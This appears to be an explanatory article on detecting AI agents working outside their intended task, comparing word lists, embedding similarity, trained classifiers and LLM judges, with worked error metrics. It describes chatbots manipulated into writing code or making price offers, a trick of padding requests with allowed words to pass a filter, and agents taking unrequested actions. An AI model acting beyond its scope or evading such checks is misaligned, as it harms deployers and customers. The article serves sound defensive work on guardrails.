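# Can domain-vocabulary checks detect an AI agent working outside its intended task?

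## What a scope check is and where it is applied

A scope check is a test that labels a request, an answer or an action as inside or outside an AI agent's scope, which is the set of tasks its deployer wants it to perform. Companies want such tests because most specialised agents, such as a shop's support assistant or a pharmacy's refill line, run on a large language model, a program trained on such a wide range of text that it can also produce essays, computer code and medical explanations. The simplest scope checks look for words. For example, messages to a pharmacy's agent should mention prescriptions or doses, so a message that mentions neither looks suspicious. Other checks compare meanings or have a second model decide.

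The best-known example of an agent leaving its scope comes from a car dealership in California. In December 2023 Chris White, a musician and software engineer, was browsing the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville when a chat window opened with the label "powered by ChatGPT". White wanted "to see how general it was", according to Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023), and asked it for a Python script. VentureBeat printed his request for a script to solve the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The bot wrote the script. Screenshots spread, other visitors joined in, and one got the bot to agree to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe with a list price of $58,195 for $1. Fullpath, the software company behind the bot, shut it down on that dealer's site.

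Accounts differ on how much trickery this took. Delcourt, Baek and colleagues, who study ways of confining language models to one application, describe the Python episode as a jailbreak, meaning that users got round the system's safeguards with adversarial wording. In White's own account, it took only a plain request, which fits the category of off-topic prompts in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024). The paper distinguishes these prompts, which are merely irrelevant to the job, from jailbreaks, which aim at harmful content. Its example is a healthcare policy chatbot that writes Python after minimal prompting.

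This happens because of how developers build these products. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* breaks an agent into a model, a set of tools (outside functions the model can use, such as a database search) and instructions. Fullpath had tailored ChatGPT to car sales, according to Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots*. Developers commonly tailor a model with a system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives along with the user's message. A system prompt does not change the model itself, as Delcourt and colleagues point out, so the model can still write Python.

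Model developers also train their models to help with requests that the system prompt doesn't address. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, makes helping the default when the deployer's prompt neither covers nor excludes a task. Its example resembles the Watsonville case. If the prompt concerns customer service for a software product and a user asks a general coding question, Claude can typically help, because the deployer would probably want it to. OpenAI ranks instructions by the authority of whoever gave them, so a developer's restriction can override a user's request, but a prompt that only describes a job may not contain a restriction to enforce. Models often decline unrelated requests on their own, as the Watsonville bot did many times in the logs that Business Insider reviewed, but they don't do so reliably, so deployers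 add a separate check.

### Scope and subject area

Imagine a pharmacy that deploys an assistant for repeat prescriptions. It takes refill requests and reports when an order will be ready, and the pharmacy wants nothing else from it. Three customers write in:

- (a) One asks whether a refill of blood-pressure tablets can be ready by Friday.
- (b) One has had swollen ankles since starting the same tablets, and asks for a diagnosis.
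- (c) One asks for a Python script that sorts a spreadsheet.

The refill question is in scope, and the other two requests are out of scope. The Python request has nothing to do with pharmacies. The diagnosis question is a near-miss request, because it comes from the assistant's own subject area and may share most of its vocabulary with a legitimate refill request. Any check that in effect tests only whether a request is about medicines will pass it.

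Near misses are common in practice. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) describes an assistant on a clinical research platform that is meant to answer only questions about configuration and documentation, but whose users might ask it for treatment choices. Answering could breach regulatory boundaries even if the information were correct. The Alan Turing Institute's *Out-of-Domain Detection* includes among its use cases a high-school mathematics tutor that should redirect university-level questions, so the boundary falls within a single subject. The Watsonville bot left its subject entirely with the Python script, but it also overstepped within car sales, where every word of a conversation can be on topic. DailyAI's *Chevy dealer’s chatbot tricked into selling car for $1* (2023) reports that the data scientist Colin Fraser posed as a manager and talked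 the bot into cutting the price of a Chevrolet Trax from $18,633 to $17,300 and adding a dinner and a resort weekend.

Scope can also include messages unrelated to the subject. The help desk of the Protein Data Bank, an archive of three-dimensional protein structures, screens out sales pitches and job applications but accepts general greetings (*RCSB PDB AI Help Desk*, 2026). A greeting such as "Good morning" contains no structural biology, but a help desk that refused it would appear to be broken.

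### Four kinds of check

A **vocabulary check** looks for listed words or phrases. It can be a blocklist, which flags a message containing a forbidden term, or an allowlist, which flags a message containing none of the expected terms. ByteChef's *Keywords*, a component of a commercial automation product, is a simple blocklist. It matches whole words against a list the customer supplies, typically competitor names or banned terms, and needs no model.

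A **similarity check** turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. It compares the message's embedding with those of a scope description or example requests. The measure is often the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. A message whose similarity falls below a chosen threshold counts as out of scope.

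A **trained classifier** is a model fitted to examples that people have labelled as in or out of scope. It can learn a boundary that no one has written down as a rule, but the Alan Turing Institute warns that training one requires many labelled examples from both categories, which are expensive to collect.

An **LLM judge** is a language model that receives a description of the scope and a text, and decides whether the text is in scope. The Protein Data Bank's help desk uses a single cheap model call to classify each incoming message as on-topic or off-topic before searching its documents.

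OpenAI distributes a ready-made judge of this kind, documented in *Off Topic Prompts*. The deployer chooses a model to act as judge, writes a short scope description, and sets a confidence threshold between 0 and 1. In the sample configuration, the scope is customer support for an online shop, the permitted topics are order status, returns, shipping and product questions, and the threshold is 0.7. For each message, the judge returns a verdict (flagged or not flagged) and a confidence score, and the guardrail acts on a flag only if the confidence reaches the threshold.

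The sample output pairs "not flagged" with a confidence of 0.85, so the confidence score expresses certainty about the verdict rather than how far off topic the message is. The judge writes this number as part of its output, and nothing in the settings ensures that verdicts with a confidence of 0.7 are right 70% of the time. The verdict also depends heavily on the scope description. The diagnosis request would fit well if the pharmacy wrote "questions about medicines", but "refill requests and order status only" would give the judge grounds to exclude it.

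### The request, the answer and the action

A check can run at three points. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* distinguishes input guardrails, which examine the user's request; output guardrails, which examine the finished answer; and tool guardrails, which examine what the agent is about to do or has just received from a tool. Microsoft counts four in its own system because it treats the tool call and the tool's response separately.

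Checking the request takes the least compute, since a rejected request need never reach the main model. The check can be blocking, meaning it finishes before the main model starts, or parallel, meaning it runs alongside the main model. A parallel check shortens the user's wait but wastes the main model's work whenever it rejects a request.

Checking an agent's answer can catch violations that checking the user's request misses. In the demonstration code of OpenAI's *How to implement LLM guardrails* (2023), a chatbot may talk only about cats and dogs and may not recommend particular breeds. A user asks which dogs suit people who like cats. The request check correctly passes the question because it is about dogs. The answer then names several breeds, so a second check scores it 5 on a 1-to-5 scale for breed advice, and the system blocks it. The demonstration also includes a request for general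 advice to a new dog owner, meant to pass both checks. The answer to that request scored 3, the lowest score that triggers blocking, so the system blocked it too.

Actions need their own check because an agent can respond to a proper request with the wrong action. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant can edit customer records and responds to the Friday refill question by changing the dose. Nothing in the customer's wording would reveal the change, and the reply might say only "Your refill will be ready on Friday." Microsoft's Task Adherence feature is meant for such cases. Microsoft says it compares an agent's planned action with the agent's assigned goal before the action takes place. In Microsoft's sample output, it flags an agent for trying to share a document outside the organisation when nobody had asked it to.

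OpenAI warns that when several agents pass work along a chain, input guardrails run only for the first agent and output guardrails only for the one that produces the final answer, so the steps in between need checks next to the tools. If a check fails to run, OpenAI's guardrail software by default treats the message as if the check had not been triggered, according to OpenAI's *Quickstart*. A deployer who wants the software to stop on an error has to turn on a stricter mode.

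### Counting the errors

A check fails when it lets an out-of-scope item through (a miss, or false negative) or flags an in-scope item (a false alarm, or false positive). Suppose the pharmacy's assistant receives 1,000 requests, 100 of them out of scope, and a check sorts them as follows (the counts are invented).

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out of scope | 80 | 20 (misses) | 100 |
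| In scope | 45 (false alarms) | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of out-of-scope items that the check flags, here 80 / 100, or 80%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are out of scope, here 80 / 125, or 64%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.71. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two values, so flagging everything does not produce a high F1. Accuracy, the share of all items sorted correctly, is much less informative, because it is 93.5% for this check and would be 90% for a check that never flagged anything.

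Precision and F1 depend heavily on how rare out-of-scope requests are. If the same check, with its 80% recall and 5% false-alarm rate (45 of 900), runs on 10,000 requests of which only 100 are out of scope, it still catches 80 of them but raises 495 false alarms. Precision falls to 14% and F1 to 0.24, although the check itself is no worse. A precision figure from a test set that is half off-topic is therefore a poor guide to precision in a deployment where out-of-scope requests are rare.

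Most checks other than simple word lists produce a score, and the deployer picks the threshold at which a score becomes a flag. ROC-AUC measures the quality of the scores without fixing a threshold. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold, and the AUC is the area under that curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen out-of-scope item gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen in-scope item, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A word list that outputs only yes or no gives a single point on the plot. For the check in the table, the area would be (1 + 0.80 − 0.05) / 2, or 0.875. A check with a high ROC-AUC can still perform poorly at the one threshold a deployer can accept, because the area also includes thresholds that would turn away a third of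 the customers.

### What each error costs

The most obvious cost of a miss is computation that the deployer pays for and a stranger uses. In 2026, developers found that Chipotle's ordering bot would also write Python, and some connected it to a coding tool as a free substitute for paid AI services (Wright, 2026, *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?*). Chipotle changed the product. The sums may be small. Yafit Lev-Aritz, a law professor at Baruch College, told Wright that the activity did not meaningfully affect Chipotle's costs.

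The cost of liability is harder to estimate. Business Insider judged that the $1 Tahoe offer was not legally binding. But in June 2026 another dealer had to revoke a buy-back offer that its chatbot had made to a customer (Hughes, 2026, *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*), and a writer at The Autopian has argued that a business that gives a machine a salesperson's job should honor the machine's offers. Both cases are near misses, because the bots sell cars and their promises were about cars. For the pharmacy, the equivalent is the diagnosis, which could also injure someone if it is wrong.

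When a scope check raises a false alarm, a customer with an ordinary question is refused and may give up on the assistant. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), which proposes a method of rejecting out-of-scope requests, warns that wrongful rejections could be more frequent for some user groups or topics than for others. It recommends using a representative sample of in-scope traffic to set the threshold.

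Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. IBM's *AI guardrails to filter content* explains that a low threshold in a filter for hateful and abusive text catches more of it but also flags harmless text, while a high threshold flags less and misses more. OpenAI advises deployers to choose a threshold based on the consequences of each error for them. It accepts some misses in its pet chatbot because the worst outcome is that an owner gets a less suitable breed of dog. The pharmacy can't treat all its misses as equally serious. Recall is 80% whether the 20 misses in the table are Python scripts, which cost the pharmacy a few cents, or requests for a diagnosis.

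## What the logic of word matching predicts

A vocabulary check depends only on whether certain words occur in a message, so anyone can predict much of its behaviour before testing it. The two designs fail in opposite ways.

A **foreign-word list** is a blocklist of terms unrelated to the agent's job. For the pharmacy's refill assistant, it might contain "Python", "essay" and "recipe". Nobody can list every subject a user might bring up, and the list misses any out-of-scope request that contains none of its terms, such as a request to plan a birthday party.

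A **domain-word list** is an allowlist of the job's own terms, such as "refill", "prescription" and "tablets". It flags any request that contains none of them, so it catches the birthday party request even if nobody anticipated that topic. But it misses out-of-scope requests that contain a listed term, such as the question about swollen ankles and blood-pressure tablets. It also wrongly flags in-scope requests that contain none, such as a customer writing "it still hasn't arrived" about an order.

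### The error rates

Let O mean that a request is out of scope and I that it is in scope. Let F mean that it contains at least one word from the foreign-word list, and D that it contains at least one from the domain-word list. P(F | O) is the probability of F given O, or in other words the share of out-of-scope requests that contain a foreign word. The error rates are then:

- Foreign-word list: miss rate = P(not F | O), false-alarm rate = P(F | I)
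- Domain-word list: miss rate = P(D | O), false-alarm rate = P(not D | I)

Recall is 1 minus the miss rate. Adding a word to the foreign-word list can only make F more common in both kinds of request, so recall and the false-alarm rate both rise or stay the same. Adding a word to the domain-word list makes D more common in both kinds, which reduces false alarms but increases misses. A longer list therefore never improves both error rates. The best words to add are common in one kind of request and rare in the other.

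Suppose the pharmacy tries both lists on 1,000 requests, 100 of them out of scope, with these results (the counts are invented):

| | Out-of-scope requests flagged (of 100) | In-scope requests flagged (of 900) | Recall | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign-word list | 40 | 18 | 40% | 2% | 40 / 58 = 69% |
| Domain-word list | 75 | 240 | 75% | 27% | 75 / 315 = 24% |

The foreign-word list rarely turns away a legitimate customer but lets most out-of-scope requests through. This matches the usual description of keyword filters. *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation* (Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, 2026) describes them as producing few false positives but many false negatives. That description refers to blocklists and doesn't carry over to domain-word lists. The domain-word list in the example catches nearly twice as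 many out-of-scope requests, but it turns away more than a quarter of legitimate customers.

The pharmacy could also combine the lists. If a flag from either list is enough, the pair catches at least 75 of the out-of-scope requests, because the domain-word list alone catches that many. It could catch all 100 if the lists overlapped as little as possible. If the pharmacy acts only when both lists flag a request, the pair catches at most 40. It catches at least 15, because 40 and 75 add up to 115 and there are only 100 requests to catch. For two checks with recalls r₁ and r₂, the bounds are:

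- Either flags: recall lies between max(r₁, r₂) and min(1, r₁ + r₂)
- Both flag: recall lies between max(0, r₁ + r₂ − 1) and min(r₁, r₂)

The same reasoning puts the false alarms between 240 and 258 for the "either" rule and between 0 and 18 for the "both" rule.

If the two lists worked independently on out-of-scope requests, the "either" rule would catch 85 and the "both" rule 30. But the lists probably agree more often than that. Both flag a request for a Python script, because it contains a foreign word and no domain word. They can also both pass a near-miss request, since it contains domain words and may contain no foreign ones. The "either" rule would then catch fewer than 85, and near misses would make up much of what it failed to catch.

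### Why longer lists help only partly

Adding enough words to the vocabulary is hard because people use many different words for the same thing. *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1987) studied the words that people spontaneously chose for objects in five areas of computer use. In every area, two people favoured the same term less than 20% of the time.

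The same four Bell Laboratories researchers had reported such experiments at length in the Bell System Technical Journal's *Human Factors and Behavioral Science* (1983). In one, 48 secretarial and high-school students wrote instructions for a typist to make the corrections marked on a text. In another, 24 cooks, from novices to cooking teachers, chose index terms for 188 recipes. Other participants described common objects or named categories for second-hand goods.

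The researchers reduced each answer to one word or a short phrase and estimated the chance that two people would choose the same one. Squaring the share of people who choose each answer and adding the squares gives this chance. If half of people said "medicine", 30% said "tablets" and 20% said "pills", the chance would be 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.38. The researchers' estimates were 0.07 for basic editing operations, 0.12 for common objects, 0.14 for second-hand goods and 0.18 for recipes.

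Picking words from data instead of guessing them roughly doubled the success rate, but even the most popular word for each thing matched only about 15% to 36% of people's choices, depending on the area and the estimation method. Three words per thing matched 37% to 67%. For common objects, 15 words per object still left 20% to 40% of choices unmatched, because so many people used rare words. Over 340 words occurred only once in that experiment.

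Expertise didn't make people more likely to choose the same terms either. Two cooking teachers choosing terms for other experts agreed 11% of the time, while two novices choosing terms for novices agreed 32% of the time. A pharmacist who writes a domain-word list may know all the correct terms but not the words customers use.

These figures overstate the problem for a scope check. In the experiments, one person's first choice of word had to match another's, whereas a domain-word list passes a request if any word in it is on the list, and a full sentence usually contains several words that could match. Susan Brennan of Stony Brook, drawing on five experiments, also reports that word choice varies greatly between conversations but little within one, and that people often adopt the terms of a computer system they are using. If the assistant opens with "Would you like to refill a prescription?",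 customers will probably say "refill" and "prescription" more often.

Longer lists also bring in more words with several senses. In *Information Retrieval*, Susan Dumais, one of the four Bell Laboratories researchers, gives the example of a search for "chip" that returns articles about semiconductors, snacks, bits of wood, golf shots and people named Chip. The pharmacy's list needs the word "tablet", but that word also lets through a question about drawing software for a tablet computer. The experiments in the Bell System Technical Journal showed a slight tendency for popular words to be less specific, so the words that would cover the most customers are somewhat more likely to turn up in other people's requests too.

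A few ambiguous words can cause many false matches. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025) used 795 cybersecurity keywords to estimate how much of various training datasets dealt with security. It stopped counting 17 of them towards a match because their broad meanings caused substantial false positives. The list also missed texts in other languages, since all the keywords were English, so the report excluded non-English prompts from the analysis. A pharmacy can't exclude its Spanish-speaking customers, though, and a check using an English domain-word list would flag most of their refill requests.

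Some messages contain no words that show their topic. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a classifier for unsafe prompts, traces many of the classifier's misses on one benchmark to fragments such as "Yes, that is the one". Annotators labelled these fragments unsafe after reading the whole conversation, but the classifier received only the fragments. A vocabulary check has the same difficulty, because a customer might write "yes" to confirm a refill or to accept an offer of computer code. The pharmacy could check the whole conversation instead of the latest message, but then a single "prescription" in the first message would make a domain-word list pass everything that followed.

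### How much keyword search missed in a lawsuit

Blair and Maron's (1985) study of legal documents, *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, is the best-known measurement of how much word matching can miss without its users noticing. It tested STAIRS, an IBM program that searched the full text of documents for words and combinations of words, on just under 40,000 documents (roughly 350,000 pages) held for the defence of a large corporate lawsuit.

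Two of the defence lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew both the case and the software turned them into queries. The lawyers had said they needed at least 75% of the relevant documents. Each search went through several revisions and ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that the results were satisfactory.

Blair and Maron then looked for relevant documents that the searches had missed. They drew random samples from parts of the collection where they expected to find some, and gave them to the lawyers, who didn't know that these documents came from outside their search results. The researchers calculated results for 40 requests and used the other 11 to check their methods. Average precision was 79%. Average recall was 20%, ranging from 2.8% to 78.7%. The recall figures are upper estimates, because the samples covered only part of the collection.

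The lawyers believed they had over 75% of the relevant documents when they had about a fifth. They had good reason to be satisfied with what they saw, since about four in five of the retrieved documents were relevant, but they never saw the relevant documents that the search missed. A pharmacy that reviews only its flagged requests is in the same position. It will notice false alarms, especially when customers complain, but a request that the check missed looks like any other request the assistant answered. To estimate recall, someone has to read a sample of the requests that the check passed.

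The searches missed documents that used different words from the query. One lawyer wanted everything about an accident, so the query combined "accident" with several proper names. Other documents called it an "event", an "incident", a "situation", a "problem" or a "difficulty", and people who might have been to blame tended to use the milder words. The minutes of one meeting began with "We all know why we're here". The searches also missed documents with misspellings such as "guage" and "flatening". For one request, the searchers had used three key terms, and the researchers later found 26 more that retrieved relevant documents. The researchers also spent over 40 hours tracing one device through the collection under five names, including "trap correction", "wire warp" and "Roman circle method", and stopped only because they ran out of time.

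However, the 20% figure is a poor estimate of a scope check's recall. Many single words retrieved thousands of documents, so the searchers often required four or five terms to appear together, and each added term lowers recall. In Blair and Maron's five-term example, the searcher has a 0.7 chance of thinking of each term, and a relevant document has a 0.7 chance of containing each one. If these chances are independent, the query finds 0.7¹⁰, or 2.8%, of the relevant documents. A foreign-word list avoids this problem because it needs only one match.

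The difficulty of predicting words does carry over. In discussing the study, Salton (1986) lists standard ways to increase recall, including removing word endings and adding synonyms. STAIRS offered both, but users still had to think of the synonyms themselves.

### Different tasks in the same words

Statistical methods can find some of the missing synonyms automatically. Dumais describes latent semantic indexing, an early relative of today's embeddings, which places words close together if they occur in similar contexts. In a demonstration with nine titles of technical reports, word matching for "human computer interaction" found three of the five relevant titles but missed two that referred to "users" and "systems". Latent semantic indexing found all five and none of the irrelevant ones.

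Imagine that the pharmacy had a perfect list, with every synonym, misspelling and translation, and no ambiguous words. The list would then reliably show what a message was about. But scope depends on what the customer wants the assistant to do, and customers can ask for different things in almost the same words:

- "My ankles are swollen so I can't come in. Is my refill ready?"
- "My refill is ready but my ankles are swollen. Should I come in?"

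The customer who can't come in wants the status of an order, which is in scope, while the customer who asks whether to come in wants medical advice, which is out of scope. Both messages contain "ankles", "swollen", "refill", "ready" and "come". A vocabulary check returns the same result for any two messages that contain the same listed words, so it will misclassify one of them unless the list includes a word that distinguishes them, such as "should".

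This sets a minimum error rate. Suppose a share q of the messages containing a particular combination of listed words is out of scope. The check must flag all of these messages or none of them, so it is wrong about a share 1 − q if it flags them and q if it passes them. No rule that uses only those words can have an error rate below the smaller of q and 1 − q on these messages. If 30% of messages that mention both refills and swelling ask for medical advice, the check will be wrong about at least 30% of them.

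The pharmacy could try adding words that signal a task instead of a subject, such as "diagnosis", to its foreign-word list. That would catch customers who use that word to ask for one, but most people with swollen ankles just describe the swelling. It would also flag a refill question like "The doctor who made my diagnosis has retired. Can I still get a refill?"

Scope can also change while the words stay the same. If the pharmacy later allows the assistant to answer questions about side effects, some requests it used to refuse will be in scope, even though customers word them as they did before.

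Shared words can mislead even systems that don't work by matching words. *Understanding LLMs in Title-Abstract Screening* (2026) examines language models that decide which papers belong in a literature review. One model accepted a paper on managing type 1 diabetes solely because it mentioned open-source software for delivering insulin. In another review, a paper on hardware testing got in even though the criteria explicitly excluded that topic.

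Near-miss requests are a bigger problem when the agent's scope doesn't closely follow a subject boundary. A shop assistant that may discuss anything to do with gardening has a scope that words can describe fairly well, but the refill assistant may perform only two tasks within a large subject. A customer who knows how the domain-word list works can also put "refill" in front of a request for Python code to pass the check.

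### Where word lists work well

Rzepka and colleagues call keyword filters "extremely fast and transparent", and for some purposes these advantages outweigh the errors. Matching words requires no call to a language model, so checking a message takes very little compute and the customer doesn't notice a delay. The filter also gives the same message the same verdict every time.

A word list's mistakes are easy to correct because its decisions are transparent. When it flags a legitimate refill request, the pharmacy can see which word was responsible, or that no domain word was present, and edit the list. The cybersecurity list's developers could trace their false positives to 17 keywords and set those aside. If an LLM judge makes the same mistake, there is no single entry to delete. The pharmacy could reword the scope description, but it would have to test again to find out what else had changed.

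Word lists also work well for strings with a fixed form. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* describes using regular expressions, which specify patterns of characters, to find identifiers such as CVE numbers. A CVE number identifies a known software flaw and consists of the letters "CVE", a year and a serial number. People don't invent synonyms for it, and it looks the same in English and Japanese sentences. Product codes and prescription numbers have the same advantages. A pattern can still miss a mistyped code, and a prescription number shows only that the message concerns a prescription. But if the pharmacy bans messages containing a recalled drug's product code, a pattern will enforce the ban more dependably than a model's estimate of meaning.

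Developers also use word lists for decisions where an error does little harm. *EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for building agents from small language models. The framework estimates how complex a request is before deciding whether one agent or several should handle it. Part of the estimate is the number of subject areas, such as law or business, whose keywords appear in the request. Each area adds 2.5 points to a score capped at 10, which makes up a fifth of the total. A misleading keyword therefore shifts the total by at most half a point, and the worst likely result is that the wrong number of agents works on the request.

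A word list can also reduce how often a slower check is needed. Rzepka and colleagues describe cascades in which a fast rule settles the clear cases and a slower method handles the uncertain ones. In the invented example, the pharmacy could refuse a request when both lists flag it, pass it when neither does, and consult an LLM judge when they disagree. Depending on how the lists overlap, the judge would receive between 257 and 343 requests instead of all 1,000. However, the pharmacy would pass up to 25 of the 100 out-of-scope requests, quite possibly including the question about swollen ankles, without consulting the judge, because neither list flagged them.

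## Laboratory comparisons of similarity checks and trained classifiers

A check that compares meanings doesn't need a word list, so it could pass "it still hasn't arrived" and flag the birthday party request even if nobody had anticipated either. The most direct test of such checks is *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, by Gabriel Chua, Chan Shing Yee and Shaun Khoo of Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech). They ran similarity checks, trained classifiers and an LLM judge on the same requests.

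Chua and colleagues wanted a check that a deployer could install before launch, when there are no real user messages to learn from. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, write system prompts for imaginary business applications, along with on-topic and off-topic user prompts for each one. To vary the results, they changed the prompt lengths, supplied random seed words and rotated the real system prompts that they gave as examples. This produced over two million pairs of system and user prompts. In their example, the system prompt describes a travel assistant, so a request for affordable hotels in Paris is on-topic and a request to debug Python code is off-topic.

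A classifier trained on these pairs learns to predict whether a user prompt is relevant to any given system prompt. The pharmacy could use it by supplying its own system prompt, without labelling any examples.

### Bi-encoders and cross-encoders

GovTech trained two classifiers, a bi-encoder and a cross-encoder. They differ mainly in when they combine the system prompt and the user prompt.

A **bi-encoder** processes the two texts separately before comparing them. An ordinary similarity check is the simplest kind. The pharmacy can compute the embedding of its system prompt once and reuse it for every message. But the model compresses the system prompt without any information about the message, so a detail like "refill requests and order status only" may barely affect the result.

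GovTech's bi-encoder adds several trained parts to a small embedding model:

1. The embedding model processes the system prompt and the user prompt separately.
2. An adapter layer adjusts the output for each text.
3. Cross-attention layers let the representation of each text draw on the other, so the classifier can weigh a phrase in the message against the relevant part of the system prompt.
4. A pooling step condenses each text into a single list of numbers.
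5. The classifier joins the two lists, and a final layer turns them into a probability that the message is off-topic.

A **cross-encoder** processes the system prompt and the message together as one sequence, so every layer can relate any word in one to any word in the other. For example, it could connect "Should I come in?" directly with "refill requests and order status only". However, it has to process the system prompt again for every message.

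GovTech's cross-encoder was only slightly slower than its bi-encoder, taking 0.031 seconds per pair on one graphics processor compared with 0.027. Input length is a bigger constraint. The cross-encoder accepts at most 514 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the system prompt and message combined, according to its model card, *stsb roberta base off topic*. The bi-encoder's limit is 1,024, according to *Off-Topic Classification Model*.

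### Results on invented requests

GovTech held back 17,201 pairs for testing. The cosine check compared the embeddings of the system prompt and the user prompt. The nearest-neighbour check compared the user prompt with three on-topic and three off-topic examples. The judge, a smaller OpenAI model called GPT-4o mini, classified the two prompts as related or unrelated without being given any examples. "Fine-tuned" means GovTech trained an existing model further on its own pairs.

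| Check | ROC-AUC | Precision | Recall | Misses per 1,000 off-topic requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 580 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 370 |
| Cross-encoder, not fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 70 |
| Fine-tuned bi-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 50 |
| Fine-tuned cross-encoder | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 10 |
| LLM judge | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 10 |

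Cosine similarity let through more than half of the off-topic requests, while the fine-tuned cross-encoder let through 1 in 100. The cross-encoder's low miss rate resulted from its training. Before fine-tuning, it caught 93% of off-topic requests, but only because it flagged so many requests overall, and nearly half of those flags were wrong.

The judge needed no training data and still matched the cross-encoder's recall. The trained classifiers were better only in precision, which Chua and colleagues consider particularly important because a false alarm blocks a legitimate user. The gap between the judge's precision of 0.95 and the cross-encoder's 0.99 widens when off-topic requests are rare. If half of the test requests were off-topic, these figures imply false-alarm rates of about 5% for the judge and 1% for the cross-encoder. Among 10,000 requests of which 100 are off-topic, each would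 catch 99, but the judge would raise about 500 false alarms and the cross-encoder about 100.

The cross-encoder's probabilities were also well calibrated on the invented data, especially below 0.2, where they indicated that a request was very likely on-topic. This gives a deployer some idea of what a chosen threshold means, which is harder to get from a judge's confidence score. GovTech typically uses thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6.

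### How much the threshold explains

Despite its 580 misses, cosine similarity separated the two kinds of request fairly well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.89. Its threshold was strict, so it flagged only the most dissimilar requests and was nearly always right about them. A looser threshold would have caught more. The nearest-neighbour check had almost the same ROC-AUC, so its higher recall probably comes mostly from a different threshold rather than better scores.

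No threshold could have made cosine similarity as good as the trained classifiers, though. Recall never falls as the false-alarm rate rises along a ROC curve, so if a threshold gives recall r and false-alarm rate f, the area under the curve is at least r × (1 − f). If half of the test requests were off-topic, as assumed above, the bi-encoder had a recall of 95% at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. At that false-alarm rate, cosine similarity, with an area of 0.89, could have a recall of at most 0.89 / 0.99, or about 90%.

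The realistic figure is much lower than this limit. If the scores of on-topic and off-topic requests follow bell curves of equal width, an area under the ROC curve of 0.89 corresponds to a recall of about 67% at a false-alarm rate of 10%. To match the bi-encoder's 95% recall, the pharmacy would have to turn away about 46% of its legitimate customers.

### Requests from other sources

GPT-4o wrote both the training data and the test data. A classifier can learn patterns specific to GPT-4o's off-topic requests, which raises its score on a test written by the same model. Cosine similarity had no such advantage because GovTech didn't train it on GPT-4o's data.

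Chua and colleagues recognised the problem and tried their two classifiers on requests from other sources. Both scored 0.99 on 326 pairs written by Gemini Pro 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The remaining results, all of them recall, were less uniform:

| Test set | Cross-encoder | Bi-encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs by GPT-4o (the main test) | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Pairs by Llama 3.1 405B | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.68 | 0.82 |
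| HarmBench | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| TrustLLM | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Harmful prompts specific to Singapore | 0.74 | 0.86 |

On the 29,635 pairs generated by Llama, the cross-encoder's misses rose from 10 to 60 per 1,000 and the bi-encoder's from 50 to 100, although the researchers call the performance on other models' data consistent. The paper's F1 of 0.99 for the bi-encoder on these pairs can't be right, since its precision of 0.97 and recall of 0.90 give 0.93.

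The last four sets are collections of harmful prompts and jailbreaks, which the researchers treated as off-topic for any reasonable business application. The cross-encoder, which had done best on familiar data, did worse than the bi-encoder on all four of these unfamiliar sets. On JailbreakBench, it missed 320 of every 1,000 off-topic prompts, and its precision was 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the bi-encoder.

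These four results are only loosely about scope. Three of the sets contain no harmless prompts, so a check that flagged everything would have perfect recall. JailbreakBench does contain harmless prompts, but it is unclear why they counted as on-topic, because a harmless request can be just as irrelevant to a system prompt as a harmful one. GovTech didn't run cosine similarity or the judge on these sets, so the study doesn't show whether they would have done better. Scores can be far lower on real traffic. On a bank's own queries, the best off-topic check in *Fence* (2026) had an average F1 of 0.66 across the two classes.

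### Sixteen knowledge bases

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (Triantafyllopoulos, Qu and colleagues, 2025) studied assistants that look up answers in a knowledge base, a fixed collection of documents. It counted a question as out of domain if the knowledge base couldn't support an answer. This is close to being out of scope but not identical, because the pharmacy's knowledge base might include a leaflet on side effects even though its assistant isn't allowed to discuss them. The paper leaves such cases to a separate policy filter.

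Where GovTech built one classifier for every application, this team fitted a separate check to each knowledge base. They started with embeddings of 768 numbers and used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the documents' embeddings vary most. Keeping only some of these directions reduced each question to a shorter list of coordinates. They then compared two families of checks:

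- **Geometric rules** draw a ball, cube or box around a new question and look at the labelled training questions inside it. The majority label decides. If there are no training questions inside, the rule flags the new one.
- **Small classifiers** (logistic regression, a support vector machine and a Gaussian mixture model) use all the training questions to fit a boundary or a statistical description of each class.

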